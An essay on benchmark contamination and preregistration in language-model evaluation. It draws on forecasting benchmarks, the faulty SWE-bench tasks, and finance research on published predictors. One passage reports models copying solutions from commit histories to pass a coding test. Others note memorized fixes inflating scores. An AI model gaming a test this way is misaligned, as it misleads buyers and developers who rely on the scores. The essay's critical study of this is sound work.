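Three live benchmarks test language model forecasts prospectively. ForecastBench gives participants 500 questions in each round, half from prediction markets and half generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. FutureX tests AI agents that search the web. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), it takes submissions every Wednesday and gives 40% of the total weight to the hardest of its four levels, which consists of open-ended questions about volatile quantities. In LiveMacroEval, models make hourly estimates of 16 US economic indicators until the government or another publisher releases the official figure.

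These tests work only if participants meet the deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that entered three weekly FutureX rounds in September 2026, and results arrived about two weeks after each submission. The researchers also submitted two versions of it to ForecastBench on time. They excluded a third version and two rival models from their results because those had run after the deadline and could have found the outcomes online.

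In LiveMacroEval, such a leak appeared within days. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, let a model keep estimating for five days after an official release, its estimates jumped to the published figure. The benchmark's main score measures how well a model's estimates would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of 0 means the estimates predicted the reaction as well as the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg did, and 1 is perfect. On releases from December 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the economists, and the other three models scored lower. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 working alone and 0.020 as a team of agents that checked one another's estimates.

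The hourly estimates make these tests look larger than they are. In a betting simulation, GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on one quarter's economic growth, but all of them depended on a single published number. Zhao and colleagues name the small number of data releases as a main limitation, and that number can grow only as new figures are published.

ForecastBench has many more questions, and its latest results are the most disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and concluded that none had ruled out both leakage and chance. The strongest claim came from *AIA Forecaster*, which reported a slightly better Brier score than the superforecasters (0.108 against 0.111), but on questions that had already resolved. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported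 a live result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

Tests of whether AI systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison has to adjust for different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed, past measurement of human ability. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall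 of 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasts with the market prices that participants had seen. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's on its questions, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better on theirs. Both margins are too uncertain for the difference between them to mean much.

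Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters three weeks earlier, which makes the hypothesis effectively preregistered. This argument isn't convincing in Cassi's case. The institute had named its system because it was already leading the ranking, probably on many of the same questions, so the results had shaped the hypothesis. A test on questions that resolved after the July announcement would not have this problem.

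The ranking also depends on decisions that prospective collection doesn't settle. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The benchmark converts scores to a scale that depends on the difficulty of all the questions so far, and the newer questions were harder.

### What a registration has to fix

A registration for a language model test must cover more than one for a clinical trial, because rewording a prompt and rerunning the test takes almost no effort. The table shows what a registration might contain for a hypothetical test of whether a model forecasts better than market prices.

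| Item | Example of an entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version name, checked at every call | Changing to a newer model midway |
| Prompts | The full text and all settings, including the maximum length of an answer | Rewording until the score improves |
| Tools | One named search service, with prediction-market sites blocked | Adding a source that happens to help |
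| Number of attempts | One forecast per question, from one setup | Reporting the best of several |
| Scoring | Average Brier score minus that of the market price at the same hour | Picking the most flattering measure |
| Exclusions | Drop questions that the market cancels; count a missing answer as 50% | Dropping the model's failures |
| Stopping date | 300 questions opened in January, scored on 15 April | Stopping when the model is ahead |

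Researchers have begun to register evaluations in this much detail. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts before any data were collected. Its program also checks after every call that the model name returned by the developer's service matches the registered one, and stops if it doesn't.

A model's name can stay the same while the hardware and settings used to run it change. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a study whose registration also fixed the graphics card, its driver and the settings of the server that ran the model. The plan allowed one change of card and driver before the first run, which the researchers made, and any later change would have ended the study. They could control all this because they ran the model themselves. Someone testing a commercial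 model usually can't see what hardware or settings the company uses.

Excluding data can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached the limit on answer length. The model looked more helpful to patients than to doctors when these empty answers were scored as the worst possible response, but less helpful to patients than to doctors when they were excluded, as the registration required.

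The same study shows why researchers should list their departures from the plan. The registration ruled out using data from the trial runs, but 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a trial run. Gringras discloses this, so readers can give those results less weight. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered after the researchers had seen one model's accuracy on two of their tests, and they disclose this in the registration. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known that the registration was late.

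Limits on attempts are harder to enforce from outside the team. ForecastBench accepts at most three entries per round from one email address, which doesn't restrict a team with several addresses. Unlogged private trials bias the results less than in a backtest, because the team has to choose its three entries before the outcomes exist. The team's best score needs to be discounted only for having been selected from those three.

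### When a newer model arrives before the answers

The main drawback of prospective testing is how long it takes. While Zhao and colleagues waited for the economic releases in their main test of GPT-5, OpenAI brought out GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. The models in the study by Bean and colleagues (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were old by the time it appeared in February 2026. Hospitals replace their software more slowly, so a validation that takes years can still be useful to them. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first Epic Sepsis Model, which dates from 2018.

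Short horizons reduce the delay. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings about ten days after submission, based only on questions generated from data, and adds a system to the main ranking after 50 days. Sports tournaments also produce results quickly. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that none of four leading models beat the betting market's Brier score over the 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, which left few chances to tell them apart.

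Stored forecasts remain useful after a developer withdraws a model. If a model recorded a forecast in 2026 about an event in 2028, anyone can score it in 2028 without access to the model. Researchers can also analyze old forecasts in new ways, as Dominus did with 423,396 resolved market forecasts that ForecastBench had published. But they can't ask a withdrawn model a new question or find out how it would have done with a better prompt. The result in 2028 will also come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in 2026.

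A researcher can also preregister a study to run on a model that has not been released yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* for studies that use a language model to classify data, where a researcher could keep changing the prompt until the desired result appears. The researcher registers the prompts, the analysis and precise criteria for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model released. For the models considered in the paper, the average wait would have been 14.5 days.

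Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people, came from an AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. There were 67 cases in which a setup produced a false finding on one model, and in 49 of them the finding did not reappear on the next model. The researchers then registered the experiment itself on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of seven false findings disappeared.

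Many of those false findings were probably luck, though. In the meals task, a setup counted as producing a false finding if it chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, and coin tosses would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Twelve of the 44 false findings (27%) reappeared on the next model, roughly what luck would produce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a new model removes lucky results, but weaker evidence about results from a prompt that biases every model in the same direction. The method also suits questions about the data better than questions about a particular model, since the researcher doesn't know in advance which model the study will use.

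Developers who need an answer the same day still have to use backtests. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) presents one with 287 questions about past events and a search tool limited to material published before each question's as-of date. Such a backtest still has problems with date filters and remembered outcomes. A developer could use it to choose among 20 versions of a system, then register the winner and test it only on questions that are still open. Any advantage the winner had gained from a leak would disappear on those questions.

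## Where does the comparison with finance and medicine break down?

Collecting answers before the outcomes exist works only for questions about the future. A capable solver could answer a mathematics or programming problem on any date. The chance that a model saw the solution in training depends on when somebody published it and how often others copied it, and testers rarely have a record of either.

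### Writing a second test to match the first

A tester can get around the missing dates by writing new problems that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model, matched them to GSM8k by the number of steps and the size of the answers, and called the new set GSM1k. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

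Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops. But the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy didn't drop. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so the researchers suspect that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones, though they say nobody can be certain without looking at the training data.

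Because arithmetic problems aren't tied to a date, a tester with a budget can commission another thousand of them, whereas there is no second 1990s on which to test a trading rule. The tester can then compare a model's scores on the old and new problems without knowing its training cutoff. This does require a clear idea of what makes two problems alike, which is fairly easy to form for school arithmetic and much harder for faults in real software.

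### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the project's code as it stood before the repair. A program then checks the model's repair by running tests that the model hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

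On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks, a problem unrelated to memory. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, for example because a function didn't have the same name as in the original repair. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could pass those honestly and the rest were sound, a model with no memory of the answers could score at most about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

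The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how that affected their scores, since OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks they remembered or how many points that was worth.

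The two faults also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

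Part of the answer to this task therefore became available only at a later date. A good programmer could have repaired the fault at any time, but could hardly have guessed a name that the project's maintainers had not yet chosen. GPT-5.2's knowledge of the later release was lookahead bias in the strict sense. Better tests would have accepted any name, which would have removed the advantage without changing the model's memory.

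OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review supervised by a researcher classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers classified 34.1% as broken.

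Excluding broken tasks that were too lenient, roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults that could reject a correct solution or mislead the model, so the most a model could honestly score would be about 75% to 77%. The best score was higher, which could be explained by good guesses about names or by memorization. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as stated, and remarks that these tasks test whether a model can guess the maintainers' choices or has memorized them.

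The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of every change to the code. This is an ordinary leak through the inputs, and deleting the later history would stop it, much as a point-in-time database excludes later accounts.

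### When remembering is the skill

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes a definition of leakage as anything that lets a model cheat by "using information that it should not have access to". In a backtest, the as-of date determines what information the model should not have, but a medical exam has no such date. A model that recalls the recommended treatment from a clinical guideline is doing what a good doctor does and what the exam is meant to test.

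Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, therefore divide memories into beneficial, uninformative and harmful ones. Recalling a guideline is beneficial, while reproducing a deleted answer option from an exam question is harmful. Models trained on two sets of exam questions reproduced 14% to 21% of the deleted options. Some of these may be guesses rather than memories of the exam, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reproduced 14% of the options in one set before the researchers trained it on those questions and 19% afterwards. It may have seen the questions earlier, or known enough medicine to guess a plausible option.

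Even beneficial memorization is hard to count, because the text a model reproduces can include boilerplate. In a sample of 400 guideline passages that a medical model had reproduced word for word, 192 were the same legal disclaimer.

Teachers draw a similar line when they check that students haven't seen the exam paper. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to multiple-choice tests. It counts a question as contaminated if the question appears online almost word for word, but not if a web page merely contains the knowledge needed to answer it. By this rule, 47% of TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions, was contaminated. The true share may be higher, since the paper's program missed many copies that people found.

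The rule would fail on a forecasting test, because a news report can reveal the answer without containing the question. Whether it is fair for a model to use memorized information depends on the cases that its score is meant to predict.

| Test | What the model remembers | Is that fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | The guideline that settles the question | Yes, because it also applies to the next patient |
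| Medical exam | That the answer to this question was C | No, because the next patient has no answer key |
| Forecast set in January 2023 | News from 2024 | No, because nobody can read next year's news |
| Software repair | How the programming language works | Yes |
| Software repair | The repair that the project adopted | No, if users want new faults repaired |

The last row has an exception. A programmer who meets a known fault should look up the published repair, and a company may want a model used for routine maintenance to remember thousands of such repairs. But the same recall is cheating when a developer presents the model's score as evidence that it can repair faults nobody has solved.

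*ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published astrophysics papers. An agent that remembers a published number can report it without doing the analysis, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the agent can do the work, which is what the score is meant to measure. The measured rates of memorization ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but according to the paper, these aren't strict upper limits.

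Testers often reword questions to check whether a model knows the material or has memorized the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The paper takes this as evidence that part of the score came from familiarity with the questions. The largest drops, of 19.8 points, were in law and ethics, where small changes of wording can change a question's meaning, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from changed meaning instead.

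A stricter method also changes the facts in the question. If the usual drug is unsafe in pregnancy, the new version can describe a pregnant patient. A model that can apply the guideline can still answer correctly, while one that has only memorized the original answer gets it wrong. But an expert has to write and check every new version.

### A published predictor fades, but a published test gets easier

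Publication affects a trading strategy and a language model test in opposite ways. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors of share returns through three periods. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
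|---|---|---|
| Sample used in the original study | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.

The fall of 26% in the middle period mostly reflects luck and selection in the original study, including unreported trials, because few investors knew of a predictor before its publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on this effect, since some investors would have read early drafts. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the article. For example, if a share that will be worth $110 in a year trades at $100, buyers earn 10%. Once an article reveals the pattern, investors bid the price up to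 $106, and later buyers earn less than 4%.

Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and returns fell less where the shares were costly or risky to trade. Further support comes from *Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020), which examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Jacobs and Müller interpret this to mean that the profits were mostly real mispricing, which obstacles to trading kept investors from removing elsewhere.

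Other evidence casts doubt on how much of the decline publication causes. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a program search 29,000 accounting ratios and keep those that had worked in the same years as the published predictors. The ratios kept 51% of their returns after those years, compared with 53% for the published predictors. If publication caused most of the decline, ratios found by a blind search should have kept more of their returns. But the search often found the same themes as the articles, so investors who traded on the articles may have reduced the ratios' returns too.

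*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that the Sharpe ratios of trading strategies fell by 43% after publication. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few shares, predicted the size of the fall better than how easy the strategy was to trade. The best single predictor was the year of publication, which could reflect either overfitting or investors trading on the published strategies, since recent studies may have involved more searching and recent investors may react faster.

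Luck probably explains less than half of the decline. A lucky result should disappear as soon as new data arrive, but according to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), average returns were only about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, and took about ten years to fall by half. The paper attributes 38 of those 50 percentage points to a real decline in expected returns. It remains unsettled how much of the decline not due to luck came from readers of the articles.

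Publishing a language model test doesn't change the ability it measures. The questions and solutions spread across the web, developers train later models on them, and scores rise even if ability doesn't. Models' abilities also improve, so a rising score reflects both this exposure and real progress.

A decline therefore means different things in the two fields. If a strategy earned 0.58% a month in a backtest and earns 0.26% today, the backtest may have been accurate and the profit real until other investors competed it away. If a model scores 80% on published problems and 70% on new ones of equal difficulty, the 70% is the better estimate of how well it could solve such problems all along, because publication didn't reduce its ability.

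A tester could still compare results before and after publication, as McLean and Pontiff did. Suppose the tester writes two equally hard sets of problems, A and B, and current models score 60% on both. The tester publishes A and keeps B secret. A year later, new models score 85% on A and 75% on B. The 15-point rise on B is progress, and the extra 10 points on A are the effect of publication. Investors can't run this experiment because they can't keep half of a market secret.

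### Clean questions about the wrong task

A test can be free of leaks and still measure something other than what its users care about. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, compares SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change they saw.

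Maintainers can be inconsistent, so they also reviewed repairs written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. If maintainers approved a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than on those tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't repair the fault.

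Leakage can't account for this gap, because both scores come from the same changes to the same projects. METR cautions that the models had a single attempt, whereas a person would usually revise after a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

Tests in finance and medicine also use substitutes for the outcomes of interest, so they differ from language model evaluations in this respect only by degree. An investor can count dollars and a hospital can count deaths, but a backtest that ignores trading costs doesn't measure what an investor would earn, and in the Kenyan clinics a language model improved the written records without clearly reducing treatment failures.

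The fields differ more in what changes over time. A trading rule can stay the same while the market changes, and a risk score can be applied to new kinds of patients. A language model with fixed weights should be as good at arithmetic in ten years as it is today. An old, clean result therefore remains true for the task tested, but by then people may want to use the model for other work.

Excluding problems that a model may have seen in training can also make a test less representative. A tester who accepts only problems from the last three months may end up relying on programming contests, because they supply dated problems with reliable answers. A company that wants help with its own software would learn more by testing models on 50 of its own unfixed bugs, which are new, private and typical of its work. Fifty bugs would be too few to rank similar models, but they might be enough to reject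 one that produces unusable code.

### Who can see the data, and who pays for a false score

McLean and Pontiff included only predictors that researchers can build from publicly available data, so another team could rebuild them and look for errors. Outsiders can't rebuild most language models to check them this way because the training data are private.

Developers sometimes publish a doubtful score with a warning. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 gave a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. OpenAI also reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, without describing the tasks. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but then outsiders have to trust the company that benefits from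 a high score.

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that lists the checks for leakage, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner part of the set. Developers wouldn't have to release their training data, but they would have to disclose details that OpenAI has withheld even in its own audits. The company published its overall findings on the two coding tests but not which tasks it had judged faulty.

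A false result also harms different people in each field. A trader who believes a flawed backtest loses their own money, so they have good reason to look for flaws, although a fund manager can pass the loss on to clients. A false risk score harms patients and the hospitals that treat them. A false coding score mainly harms the model's buyer, since the developer has already made the sale by the time the model disappoints. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team around a model because of its score, unaware of the test's faults.

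But developers also rely on these scores. OpenAI, which withdrew support for both tests, says they inform its decisions about deployment and safety. When a developer uses a coding score to judge whether a model could be dangerous, underestimating the model is the worse mistake. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error. Tests that reject correct solutions are the greater risk for this purpose because they make the model look less capable.

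Regulators get more information in finance and medicine than they do about language models. American companies have to file their accounts, researchers have to register many clinical trials, and a drug maker has to submit evidence from trials before it can sell a new drug. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is too coarse to show whether a model trained on a particular exam question or news report.

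Legal duties don't guarantee disclosure, as the many late trial registrations show, and outsiders can find serious errors without such duties. Wong and colleagues didn't need Epic's training data to find that its first sepsis model performed poorly, because they could run it on their own hospital's patients. Epic had built the model from other patients' records, so its training data was unlikely to include the outcomes used in the test. Someone testing a language model can't assume that about any answer that was public before the model's release.
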